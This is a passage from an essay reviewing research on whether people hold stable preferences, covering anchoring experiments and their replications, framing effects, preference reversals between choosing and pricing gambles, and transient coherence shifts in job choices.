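Students may have inferred from the first question whether the reading would be enjoyable, because people rarely get paid to attend something enjoyable. In a third experiment, Ariely first read aloud for a minute so that students could judge for themselves. The instructions showed both versions of the question and explained that the last digit of a student's social security number determined which one to answer. The effect was at least as large. About half of the 35 students who had considered paying would attend for free, compared with 9 percent of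 the 46 who had considered being paid.

The result doesn't show that a question can make people value any unpleasant experience. Students in both groups of the third experiment would on average have needed payment to attend, $1.13 in one and $4.46 in the other. The question seems to have changed whether perhaps four in ten students saw attending as something to pay for or be paid for, while most of the rest disliked the idea either way. Ariely and colleagues also chose an ambiguous experience on purpose, and they accept that some experiences are clearly good or bad. Oddly, the size of the payment students considered, such as $1 or $9, had no effect.

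### Replications with random numbers

The early results were so strong that other researchers tried to repeat them, with very mixed success. A Swedish team led by Oscar Bergman found a clear effect of social security digits among 116 undergraduates for five of six products. But when the economists Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis had 78 people generate random numbers on a computer in 2012, they found no effect for any of six products. For the four products comparable with the originals, people with the highest numbers offered slightly less than people with the lowest.

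Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, explain why economists should be cautious about surprising first findings. Suppose one surprising idea in ten is true and experiments detect a true effect 35 percent of the time, an estimate they cite for psychology. Out of 1,000 experiments, 35 will detect a real effect, and about 45 will find a nonexistent one by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold. Fewer than half of the positive results are then correct. This calculation understates the reliability of the original team's finding, because they found arbitrary coherence in six experiments, often with p-values far below the threshold. But it shows why a few independent replications are so valuable.

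Maniadis and colleagues repeated the experiment with the unpleasant sounds and did not find a significant effect. Researchers often compare such results using Hedges' *g*, the difference between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups divided by the standard deviation of the prices. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The replication's *g* was 0.22, compared with an average of about 1.3 in the original sound experiments with fixed anchors. Because the replication had only 116 participants, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 0.6. The replication therefore casts more doubt on the size of the original effect than on its existence.

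Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, tried to find out why the results for products differed. Some of their students used social security digits and others drew from a deck of cards numbered from 0 to 99, while some took part in class and others signed up for a laboratory study. Neither the源 of the anchor nor the setting made a detectable difference. In their three experiments, raising the anchor by a dollar raised the price by 19 to 26 cents. Having students first recall what they had paid for similar products did not weaken the effect. Across 30 comparisons from five studies, including the failed replication by Fudenberg and colleagues, the average correlation between anchor and price was 0.27.

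Yoon and colleagues found that anchors had a stronger effect when they covered more of the range of prices people would plausibly pay. In their first experiment, 91 percent of students would pay less than $25 for the chocolates, so both $25 and $75 would have seemed too high to almost everyone. For the keyboard, the same two amounts covered most of the range, and the anchoring effect was stronger. One would expect this if people have a range of acceptable prices and an anchor mainly affects which price they choose within it. This may also explain part of the failure by Fudenberg and colleagues, whose anchors covered the least of the range.

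Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, made the anchor as obviously random as they could. Each of 316 people in Amsterdam rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, usually while an experimenter watched. They said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price and then named the least they would accept. The average was €6.07 for people with anchors above the median and €5.79 for those with anchors below it. Each extra euro on the anchor raised the price they named by about 2 cents, and the data rule out an effect much larger than 14 cents. The estimate is smaller than any of Yoon and colleagues' three, although their students were buying and these participants were selling. Of the 316 participants, 51 named a price that contradicted the yes or no they had just given, so people don't always treat their first answer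 as a precedent.

Ioannidis and colleagues calculated effect sizes for these and other experiments with real payments. Each effect size is the ratio of the average price in the high-anchor group to the average in the low-anchor group.

| Experiment | Source of the anchor | Ratio | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues, products | Social security digits | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| Ariely and colleagues, long sounds | Social security digits | 1.62 | 1.14 |
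| Bergman and colleagues, products | Social security digits | 1.43 | 0.79 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, buying products | Computer's random number | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Maniadis and colleagues, sounds | Amount set by the experimenters | 1.29 | 0.22 |
| Yoon and colleagues, products | Digits or cards | 1.30 | 0.62 |
| Ioannidis and colleagues, wine | Die | 1.05 | 0.09 |

### Do people think the number means something?

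Ioannidis and colleagues conclude that anchors change prices only when people believe the anchors are informative. This can happen even with social security digits, which about a third of participants in one earlier experiment said they had considered informative. On this view, the original students mistook a meaningless number for an informative one, and calling the result an anchoring bias is misleading.

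Their conclusion depends heavily on which anchors they count as uninformative. They include only those from their own experiment and the experiments of Fudenberg and colleagues. They classify Yoon and colleagues' cards as doubtful because the instructions didn't rule out a link between the number and the product's real price. This objection is fair for the third experiment, where each product had its own deck with numbers chosen to suit it. It seems weaker when students drew from a single deck that ran from 0 to 99, because they had less reason to find meaning in the number.

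Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, in *Anchoring in Economics*, reach a less extreme conclusion from 53 studies of what people would pay or accept. The overall correlation between anchor and price was 0.27 (a *g* of roughly 0.55). It was 0.42 for anchors with some relevance to the product, 0.28 for numbers that experimenters gave without explanation, and 0.21 for explicitly random numbers. At a correlation of 0.21, the anchor accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in prices, compared with 27 percent for the keyboard in the original experiment. Li and colleagues count social security digits as random, which partly explains why they find an effect where Ioannidis and colleagues find none. Effects also tended to be smaller in more recent studies.

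The largest review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, published in *Management Science*, covers 2,601 effect sizes for judgments of all kinds, including factual ones. The average effect is large (*g* = 0.83) and remains large after corrections for publication bias. But the review also finds that effects are smaller or absent when anchors are random numbers and when people have money at stake. Money may matter less than this suggests. Li and colleagues found no clear difference between paid and hypothetical decisions, and *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 people, found that incentives had little or no effect on anchoring, although less informative anchors had weaker effects.

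Informative numbers clearly affect what people will pay, while random numbers have much less effect, and perhaps none when everyone can see that they are random. That weakens the case for constructed preferences, because someone with a stable taste can have good reasons to react to an informative number. Someone who loves a wine still shouldn't pay $40 for it if the shop next door sells it for $20, so a hint about the shop price can change what they will pay without changing their taste. The participants in Amsterdam may have reasoned this way when they traded their wine in small markets after first pricing it. Their prices moved toward those of the people they had traded with, even though the die had not affected what they would pay.

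A hint of this kind shouldn't matter much for an unpleasant sound, because the sound has no shop price and participants have already heard it. Someone who knew she wanted 40 cents to hear it again could ignore a question about 50 cents. The best evidence for arbitrary coherence would therefore come from sounds, but the independent replication with sounds found a much smaller effect.

### Knowing the ranking but not the price

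A defender of stable preferences could accept all the original results and say that people know what they like but not how to express it in money. On this reading, the students knew they preferred the keyboard to the trackball and had trouble only with putting a dollar value on each.

Some of Ariely and colleagues' own results support this. After pricing the long sounds in the third experiment, the students ranked them among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus, buying spoiled milk and having a blood test. Students with high social security digits had asked for about 60 percent more money than those with low digits, but the digits had no detectable effect on where they ranked the sound. With ninety students, the experiment could have missed a weak effect, but it would probably have detected one as strong as the effect on prices. In the fifth experiment, the order of the anchors also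 had no clear effect on whether students would rather hear the sound or have a finger squeezed in a vise.

Kahneman and colleagues compare prices to ratings of loudness. If people assign numbers to tones without a reference point, one person may use numbers around 10 and another numbers around 500, but both will give similar ratios between a loud tone and a soft one. Their different numbers don't mean that they can't hear how loud a tone is. In the second experiment, the ratios between prices for different lengths of sound were similarly stable, whichever anchor people had seen.

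Ariely and colleagues reply that a dollar is not an arbitrary unit, because people know what else it would buy. They also produced the same pattern without money. In their sixth experiment, 59 people tasted a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar and heard the unpleasant tone. Some then considered whether they would rather drink a cup of the mixture or listen to the tone for one minute, and others considered the same choice with a three-minute tone. Afterward, the one-minute group would listen for up to 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, and the three-minute group for up to 162 seconds.

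The reply seems right about trade-offs. A price implies a ranking, since someone who will pay up to $56 for a keyboard prefers it to $50 in cash, and someone who will pay only $16 prefers the cash. If two random digits can decide which a person prefers, that ranking was not settled beforehand. But people may still have firm views about which of two wines is better or which of two annoyances is worse, without having decided how much of one good thing they would give up for another. That fits the claim that people have values but no fixed weights for them before they are asked, but not the stronger claim that nothing relevant existed.

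The agreement about keyboards and trackballs is also weaker evidence for stable preferences than it looks, because almost everyone would expect a keyboard to cost more. Similarly, the students had read that one wine was better than the other. These comparisons are as easy as the one between replies A and C, where one reply is both shorter and more tactful. A harder test would be to see whether anchors change how people rank two quite different things they like about equally.

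### More noise, more anchoring

Anchoring also affects answers to factual questions. In a study that Yoon and colleagues describe, some people first considered whether the Mississippi was longer than 70 miles, and their median estimate of its length was 300 miles. Others first considered 2,000 miles, and their median estimate was 1,500. The river's actual length, about 2,320 miles, didn't depend on the question. A price that someone states after seeing an anchor could likewise be a poor estimate of a value the person already holds.

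Lee and Morewedge (2022), in *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects*, develop this idea in 11 experiments with 3,552 people. They distinguish the bias toward an anchor from the noise in a person's judgment. Without the bias there is no anchoring effect, but noise determines how large the effect is. People judge larger quantities less precisely, so they find a wider range of answers plausible and an anchor can shift their answers further. As predicted, anchoring effects grew with the size of the quantity, both for prices of items such as hotels and donuts and for the number of dots in a picture. Using data from the hotel experiments, *Sharp Bounds on the Variance of General Regression Adjustment in Randomized Experiments* (2024) estimates that reading about a five-star hotel first, instead of a one-star hotel, raised what people would pay for another hotel by about $101.

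An invented example shows how this could happen with a stable preference. Suppose a keyboard is worth exactly $40 to someone, but her sense of its value is noisy, with variance ν². She treats the anchor as a second clue, with variance τ². The best compromise between the two gives the anchor a weight of

ν² / (ν² + τ²)

If the weight is 0.2, she states an average price of $48 after an anchor of $80 and $34 after an anchor of $10. Doubling ν² raises the weight to one third and moves her average prices further apart, to about $53 and $30. The keyboard's value to her stays the same throughout. If she knows the anchor is random, τ² is in effect infinite and the anchor should have no influence, as Ioannidis and colleagues found with their die.

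The example fits Yoon and colleagues' results quite well, since price changes of 19 to 26 cents per dollar correspond to weights of about 0.2 to 0.25. It fits the original keyboard result less well. The average digits in the lowest and highest fifths were probably about $80 apart, and the average prices were $40 apart, which implies a weight of about one half. The students would have had to trust two digits of their social security number as much as their own judgment of the keyboard's value.

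Noise alone also doesn't explain why the first anchor influenced prices more than the latest one. If the students had consulted a stable value afresh for each sound, the latest anchor should have mattered at least as much as the first. A defender of stable preferences can add that the students remembered their first price and stayed close to it. Noise, a biased first answer and memory together would produce arbitrary coherence in someone who had a preference all along.

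Researchers could test the noise account by checking whether the people whose answers vary most when a question is repeated are also the most susceptible to anchors. They would need a good measure of each person's susceptibility. Röseler, Weber and colleagues analyzed more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found that existing measures are too inconsistent to rely on.

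## Framing effects and preference reversals

Random numbers change the prices people give much less than the first anchoring experiments suggested, so anchoring alone is weak support for the view that people construct their preferences. In framing experiments, researchers describe the same options in two ways, without any irrelevant number, and see whether people's choices change. In experiments on preference reversals, they keep the description the same and change how they ask for people's preferences, for example by asking people to choose between two gambles and later to price each one.

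These experiments address the issue more directly than repeating the same question does. Ordinary noise occasionally changes a person's answer, but not the answer they give most often. Noise is therefore a poor explanation if most people prefer one option under one wording and the other option under another, in the direction researchers predicted.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One group of 152 students chose between a program that would certainly save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain program.

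Another 155 students read about the same programs described in terms of deaths. Under the certain program, 400 people would die. Under the risky one, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose the certain program. If the two groups were alike, at least half the students would have answered differently had they read the other version.

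Tversky and Kahneman explain the shift with prospect theory, their account of how people make risky choices. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a neutral point, and each further life saved or lost counts for less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that *x* lives count as *x* to the power 0.88, and ignore the theory's adjustments to the probabilities. Saving 200 people is then worth 106 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 93, so the certain program looks better. Losing 400 people counts as −195 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 as −186, so the risky program looks better. Both calculations use the same exponent, and the wording changes only the neutral point, from everyone dying in the first to everyone living in the second.

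The disease problem has replicated much better than anchoring with random numbers. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, by Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 36 teams repeated the problem, and the framing effect was clear but distinctly smaller than in 1981. FORRT's catalog of replications, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, lists four replications of the 1981 article, which also contained several other problems, and classifies all four as successful. One of them found the effect with both real and hypothetical diseases.

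Noise could not cause a shift if it affected answers equally under both wordings, but it could if some people found one wording more confusing. If everyone chooses the program they prefer at least half the time, noise can move a group's choices by at most 50 percentage points, which is the size of the shift in the original experiment. For noise to explain that whole shift, 44 percent of the students would have to prefer the certain program, always choosing it when they read about lives saved but choosing at random when they read about deaths. The other 56 percent would have to choose at random when they read about lives saved and always choose the other program when they read about deaths. This combination is hard to believe. Noise could explain more of the smaller shifts in the replications, but if a wording mainly confuses people who prefer one program, the wording is still affecting the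 result.

### Do both versions carry the same information?

A better defense of stable preferences is that the two groups of students did not really answer the same question. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that speakers don't choose at random between logically equivalent descriptions. For example, people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener can learn something from the phrase. An official who describes a program by the lives it saves may likewise be hinting that the program is good. A student who takes the hint is responding to information, like a shopper who treats an anchor as a clue to the shop price.

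David Mandel objects that in ordinary English, "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be. On that reading, the certain program should save more people on average than the risky one. If "400 people will die" means at least 400, the certain program should save fewer. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible could then choose the certain program in the first version and the risky one in the second without being inconsistent. Mandel's results suggested that precise wording would eliminate or greatly reduce the framing effect. But in *Exactly*, Joe and Leif (2013) repeated the problem with precise wording, and the effect remained.

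Neither objection applies well to another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems. They told 85 students about a game with a 75 percent chance of ending immediately with no prize. Students who got past that stage would receive either $30 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $45, but they had to choose before the game began. In this version, 74 percent chose the $30. Another 81 students chose between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $45, and only 42 percent chose the $30. Both versions offer the same overall chances of the same prizes, because 80 percent of 25 percent is 20 percent. Students also knew that one in ten of them would play for real money.

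Nobody is likely to read "$30" as "at least $30" here, and it is hard to see what a two-stage description would hint at. Some students may not have multiplied the chances. If so, they made a mistake in at least one version, much as someone can get 17 × 24 wrong although the answer is fixed. But it isn't obvious which answer was mistaken. A student who realized the two problems were the same would still have to decide whether she wanted the $30 or the better prize.

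### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

As Koriat notes, the constructive view owes much of its influence to cases in which equivalent methods of elicitation produce different preferences. The classic cases come from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. One of their pairs consists of a P bet, named for its high probability of winning, and a $ bet, named for its large prize:

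- The P bet has a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1.
- The $ bet has a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2.

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in several pairs of this kind. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. All the bets were imaginary. Averaged over six pairs, the answers fell into four groups:

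| | Priced the P bet higher | Priced the $ bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the $ bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Students chose the $ bet over the P bet about half the time but priced it higher 88 percent of the time. Almost three-quarters of them priced the $ bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the $ bet but pricing the P bet higher, was rare.

 

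Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether errors alone could explain this. Suppose that a student truly prefers the P bet with probability *p*, and that students get their own preference wrong at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. If *a* and *b* are the shares in the top row of the table and *c* and *d* those in the bottom row, then

*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / ((*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*))

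The table gives about 0.29, but *p*(1 − *p*) is at most 0.25, when *p* is one half, so no error rates fit the data. Near-indifference doesn't explain the reversals either. Students rated the strength of each choice from 1 to 4. Among the students who chose the P bet, those who then priced the $ bet higher had given an average rating of 3.10, compared with 3.06 for those whose prices agreed with their choice.

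Repeating the same question can miss an inconsistency that appears when preferences are measured another way. Lichtenstein and Slovic report that one student in a later experiment chose three times between an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points, with small losses otherwise. The student picked the second bet every time. In the pricing task, however, the student priced the first bet at 500, 650 and 550 points and the second at 400 points each time. The two methods therefore gave opposite rankings, even though the student ranked the bets consistently within each method.

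That experiment used real payoffs and careful individual instructions, and 11 of its 14 participants made the predicted reversal at least sometimes. Plott and fellow economist David Grether still suspected that the effect would vanish or shrink greatly with stronger incentives and stricter controls, but it persisted in their 1979 experiments. They reported that incentives made it stronger, although later economists questioned the measure behind this finding. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, with both favorable bets and bets that would lose money on average.

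### Different methods, different weights

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that choosing and pricing draw attention to different attributes of a bet. A price is an amount of money, so people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward for the chances and the possible loss, but they tend not to adjust far enough. The resulting error is small for the P bet, where a sensible price is close to the $4 prize, and large for the $ bet, where people start from $16. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and give more weight to the chances of winning. One participant told the researchers that choosing and pricing "gave me two different perspectives on the problem."

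Their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. Students chose the P bet more often when the $ bet carried the larger possible loss (the correlation across pairs was 0.82), but the difference in losses had no such effect on prices. The ratio between the two prizes correlated at 0.55 with how many students priced the $ bet higher, but hardly at all with how many chose the P bet. If both answers came from a single ranking, a change in the bets that affected one should also have affected the other.

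The students in this experiment named the most they would pay for each bet, instead of the least they would accept. They still made the predicted reversal more often than the opposite one, but by a smaller margin, 27 percent to 13 percent. The bets were different too, so the comparison with the first experiment is rough. But buyers priced the $ bets close to their average value, while sellers in the first experiment had asked for $3.56 more than the average value. This suggests that even two ways of asking for a price can lead people to weigh the features of a bet differently.

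Preferences can reverse without any noise if a rater's weights differ between tasks. If the boiler rater's weight on tact is 0.45 when she chooses between the replies and 0.55 when she scores them one at a time, she picks A but gives B the higher score. She could repeat each task every day and always give the same answers to it.

Reversals might also occur because people's choices are circular. Someone might prefer the $ bet to $5, $5 to the P bet, and the P bet to the $ bet. Her prices would then match her choices, and she would still show a reversal. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman distinguished this explanation from mispricing by offering people a sure amount between their two prices. Suppose someone chooses the P bet but prices it at $4 and the $ bet at $6. If she then takes $5 over the $ bet, she priced the $ bet too high relative to her own choices. The researchers attributed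 most reversals to overpricing of the $ bet and at most about a tenth to circular choices.

Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, point out that participants' payments in that experiment depended only on which bet they priced higher, so they had no financial reason to get the amounts right. They also note that the term "overpricing" implies that choices are the standard for judging prices, and they take no position on which method reveals a true preference.

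### What noise and imprecision can explain

Lichtenstein and Slovic's test assumes that students make errors at the same rate whichever bet they prefer. If the rates differ, noise can produce lopsided results. In an example from Loomes and Pogrebna, with £6 and £8 standing in for their unspecified amounts, a hundred people are equally likely to choose either bet. Each bet is worth £6 to them, meaning that they would choose it over £6 half the time. Their choices involving the $ bet are noisier, so 27 percent of the time they would still take it over £8, compared with only 7 percent for the P bet.

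In the circle that matches the usual reversal, a person chooses the $ bet over £8, £8 over the P bet, and the P bet over the $ bet. The probability of this is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 12.6 percent. The probability of the opposite circle is 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73, or about 2.6 percent. Of 100 people, a researcher would therefore expect 12 or 13 to make the first kind and two or three to make the second. A standard test on a split of 12 to 3 would reject the hypothesis that both kinds are equally likely, even though everyone values the two bets equally and only noise produces the circles.

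Imprecise preferences could have a similar effect on prices. MacCrimmon and Smith suggested in 1986 that people can name a wider range of high prices for the $ bet than for the P bet. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's example, no sensible person would ask more than $4 for the P bet, but someone unsure of the $ bet's value could ask $6 or $8 for it without being obviously wrong. She may then price the $ bet above the P bet even though she would choose the P bet.

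The same reasoning predicts the opposite reversal when people answer in chances instead of money. Suppose people are asked what chance of winning £60 would be as good as each of two bets. They can defend any answer up to 70 percent for the P bet, a 70 percent chance of £15, but only answers up to 30 percent for a 30 percent chance of £40. Butler and Loomes (2007), in *Imprecision as an Account of the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, measured people's uncertainty about their preferences and found that a model of imprecision predicted both kinds of reversal, one of which had apparently never been reported before.

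This is a success for the idea of imprecision, but it doesn't rule out changing weights. People may pay more attention to prizes when asked about money and to chances when asked about chances, which would also reverse the pattern. Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015) found in *On preference imprecision* that imprecision varies coherently with the structure of the lotteries, so it seems to be more than a label for whatever researchers can't explain.

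Loomes and Pogrebna ran a stronger test by asking the same people the same questions several times. Their 184 participants chose eight times between a 25 percent chance of £50 and an 80 percent chance of £12. They also chose four times between each bet and each of several sure amounts. Loomes and Pogrebna used these choices to estimate the sure amount at which each person would choose the bet half the time. Finally, participants valued each bet directly four times by moving a slider, and the researchers used the median of the four values.

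| | Value estimated from choices | Value stated directly |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the $ bet | £6.55 | £18.32 |
| Average for the P bet | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| People who usually chose the P bet but valued the $ bet higher | 12 | 117 |
| People who usually chose the $ bet but valued the P bet higher | 1 | 1 |

Taking the median of several answers should have greatly weakened the effect if noise were the main cause, but 117 people showed the usual reversal and one showed the opposite. Eighty-five of the 117 chose the P bet all eight times, although they valued the $ bet at more than £12, the most that the P bet could pay. The task didn't mention buying or selling, and the slider always started at zero, so neither trading language nor a high starting point can explain the high values.

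People were also consistent within each method. Those who gave high values to one $ bet tended to give high values to another, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but the correlation between people's stated values for a $ bet and the values estimated from their choices was only 0.17. The values people gave to $ bets and P bets were only weakly related, so a simple account in which everyone starts from the prize and reduces it by a personal fraction doesn't fit well. Loomes and Pogrebna conclude that valuing and choosing involve different mental processes, but they don't have a model of how people arrive at the values.

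### Repeated auctions and a money pump

The best evidence that people can stop reversing their preferences comes from markets. In 1996, James Cox and Grether reported experiments in which participants priced bets in repeated auctions. As the discovered preference hypothesis predicts, the usual reversals appeared at first, but after five rounds people's bids mostly agreed with their choices, and the remaining reversals were no longer clearly more common in one direction.

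However, participants in an auction also learn what other people will pay, and may move toward that price regardless of their own preferences. The students who bid to hear unpleasant tones may have done this. Repetition alone doesn't seem to prevent reversals, since Loomes and Pogrebna's participants made more than a hundred choices between and around the valuation tasks and still reversed their preferences.

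Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to persuade 11 of the participants in their experiment with real payoffs to change their inconsistent answers. Six changed at least one answer after a little discussion. Three changed only after the experimenter explained a money pump, a series of trades that exploits the inconsistency. For example, the student whose last prices were 550 and 400 points could buy the first bet for 550, swap it for the second, which the student preferred, and sell that one for 400. The student would lose 150 points each round. The other two participants refused to change anything and insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings.

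The nine who changed their answers may have recognized a mistake, which would suggest that they already had a preference and had misreported it. But the experimenter became more and more directive when people resisted, so some may just have been agreeing with the experimenter. A money pump also gives people a reason to make their answers consistent without telling them which answer to change, since a student could avoid the loss either by lowering the price of the first bet or by choosing it over the second.

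### What people bring to the question

Noise may be enough to explain a moderate excess of one kind of reversal when each person answers only once, and imprecise preferences could add to that excess. Noise can't plausibly explain 117 reversals in one direction and one in the other when the researchers used the median of several answers. Nor does it explain why the size of a possible loss affected choices but not prices. Explaining those results requires weights that depend on the task, or something very similar. Explaining the disease problem requires a different kind of dependence, in which the wording sets the point from which people count gains and losses.

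People may have had a preference beforehand even if framing shifts their answers predictably, because the framing could bias how they report it. Tversky and Kahneman compare framing to looking at two mountains from different places, which can make either one seem taller. Mountains have heights before anyone looks at them, so the comparison fits a biased report of an existing preference better than a constructed preference. But to treat one answer as biased, a researcher needs some reason to trust the other, and researchers have not agreed on one for the disease problem.

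Another of their problems does have a clear standard. They asked 150 students to make two decisions together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three percent chose both the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The risky gain and the sure loss, the combination the fewest students chose, give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 students the two combinations with the sums already done, all of them chose the better one. Students in both groups surely preferred more money to less before anyone asked, and the framing kept the first group from applying that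 preference.

People also bring such values to preference reversal experiments. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, participants chose the P bet 97 percent of the time when the $ bet had a 10 percent chance of winning, and 43 percent of the time when the $ bet had a 40 percent chance. They wanted larger prizes and better odds, and reacted sensibly when either changed. But they seem to have lacked a single rate for trading prize size against odds that they used both when choosing between bets and when valuing them.

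## Whether a preference built by one answer lasts until the next

A person with no fixed rate for trading one good thing against another can still settle on a rate while answering a question. Suppose the boiler rater started Monday with no ranking of replies A and B and came to prefer A as she read them. If that preference lasts, she will pick A again on Thursday. If it fades completely, her next answer depends on whatever she notices on Thursday. If it fades and she returns to an earlier leaning, her answer depends mostly on how strong that leaning is.

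The constructive account doesn't predict how often people will change their answers. Its supporters can explain a rate of zero by saying that the first preference lasted, and a rate of 50 percent by saying that it didn't. To make a prediction, they have to say what remains after someone answers and how long it lasts. Most experiments on construction don't help because, as Kivetz and colleagues note, they measure only the immediate effect.

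### Two job offers

Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak, in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked 80 students to imagine looking for a job in marketing. The students first rated possible job features, such as a short commute or a cubicle instead of an office. They then received two offers. A store called Splendor offered a private office and a short commute, while Bonnie's Best offered more money and more vacation. Half the students were told that Splendor was in a fun part of town and Bonnie's Best in a dull industrial one, and the locations were swapped for the rest.

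More than four in five students chose the job in the better location. When they rated the other features again, their ratings had moved to support their choice. Students who chose Splendor rated its features more favorably than before and its rival's less favorably, although a lively neighborhood has no bearing on how unpleasant a cubicle is to work in. The researchers call such changes coherence shifts.

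In a second experiment, without the difference in location, they told students to wait before deciding because another company might buy one of the stores. Students leaning toward Bonnie's Best changed their ratings while they waited, but those leaning toward Splendor showed a clear change only after deciding. So at least some of the shift happens before people commit, and isn't just a way of justifying a decision afterward.

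The shifts don't seem to last. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, had 28 students rate the features a third time, a week after choosing. On a scale from −5 to 5, an index of how far the ratings favored the chosen job rose from 0.41 before the choice to 0.95 just after it, then fell to 0.10 a week later. In a second experiment, 82 students chose between two pairs of jobs and rated the features again 10 to 15 minutes later. The shift had disappeared in three of the four groups. Students who had chosen Bonnie's Best over Splendor still showed it, and the researchers had no clear explanation.

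These results have some weaknesses. Students also rated how much each feature mattered, and the gap between features that favored their choice and those that didn't, initially 1.3 points, was still 0.4 points a week later. The wording also changed, because the questions asked about a cubicle "at Bonnie's Best" just after the choice but about cubicles in general before and later. Some students may have liked the cubicle more because they pictured it together with the higher salary, and that effect would vanish once the questions stopped naming the company. Simon and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it could explain why the ratings of all the features moved in the predicted direction.

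In *The Elasticity of Preferences* (2016), people did the whole task again six to eight weeks later. By then, their ratings had returned to near their original levels. The ratings then shifted again to support whichever option people chose the second time.

### Why there is a baseline to return to

If people made up their attitudes to commuting from nothing each time, we wouldn't expect their ratings to return to where they started. The return suggests that something existed before the first choice and survived it. The students' choices also tended to agree with their original ratings, and Simon and colleagues conclude that the shifts amplify existing preferences rather than reverse them.

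A rater's answers can change even when her baseline is stable. Suppose her usual weight on tact is 0.45, which puts A ahead of B by 0.4 points. As she starts to lean toward A on Monday, her weight on tact falls to 0.35, and A's lead grows to 1.2. By Thursday her weight is back at 0.45, but a run of curt replies makes her notice B's courtesy first. Her weight on tact rises to 0.55, and B comes out ahead by 0.4. Her answer has changed, though she may have felt fairly sure both times. The same shifts in weight would not have changed her answer if A had started far ahead.

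A random preference model could also explain part of the job results. If people's weights vary from hour to hour, students who dislike commuting that day will tend to choose Splendor and will also rate a short commute highly just afterward. A week later, their average rating will be back to normal, even though choosing changed nothing. The experiment with the two locations suggests this isn't the whole explanation, because a student's mood about commuting didn't affect which neighborhood Splendor was in. But the researchers sorted students by the job they chose rather than by the location they read about, so passing moods could have contributed.

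### Learning a trade-off or learning an answer

Simon and colleagues expect choices to have a more lasting effect on preferences when the features are new to people, as with a first stroller, or when people keep returning to a decision, like someone who regrets buying a car every time he fills it up. Hoeffler and Ariely's experiment with annoying noises suggests that the kind of choice also matters. Some students began with 20 hard choices, in which the sound that paid more was also louder. Others began with 20 easy ones, in which the two sounds were equally loud and long but one paid less. Everyone then chose a sound from each of 45 new pairs and rated the sounds, so that the researchers could count how often students had chosen a sound they later rated lower.

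Students who started with easy choices felt surest of their preferences during the 45 choices, and those who started with hard ones felt least sure. The evidence that hard choices made preferences more stable is weaker, since the total number of contradictions did not differ significantly between the two groups. In Koriat's study, people were more likely to repeat answers they felt sure of, but here an easy start apparently made students confident without making them more consistent.

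In another of the experiments, 39 students made 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens, and then rated all the ovens. They picked an oven they later rated below one of its rivals in 60 percent of the first six choices and 49 percent of the last six. Picking at random would give about 67 percent, so the students began only slightly better than chance and were still far from consistent at the end. The improvement is ambiguous because the ratings came right after the last choices, so they would match those choices better than the early ones even if the students' preferences had merely drifted.

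In 2008, the marketing researchers On Amir and Jonathan Levav used decoys to argue that people can also learn to repeat a choice without learning a trade-off. Suppose the rater sees A and B together with the decoy C. She can pick A every time because it clearly beats C. Her flip rate is zero, but she has never had to decide how much brevity she would give up for tact. If she then sees a reply E in place of C, scoring 6 for brevity and 5 for tact, halfway between A and B, she may not know which to pick. People who are unsure of their weights often take the middle option as a compromise. Amir and Levav found that people who had practiced with decoys were less certain how much each feature mattered to them.

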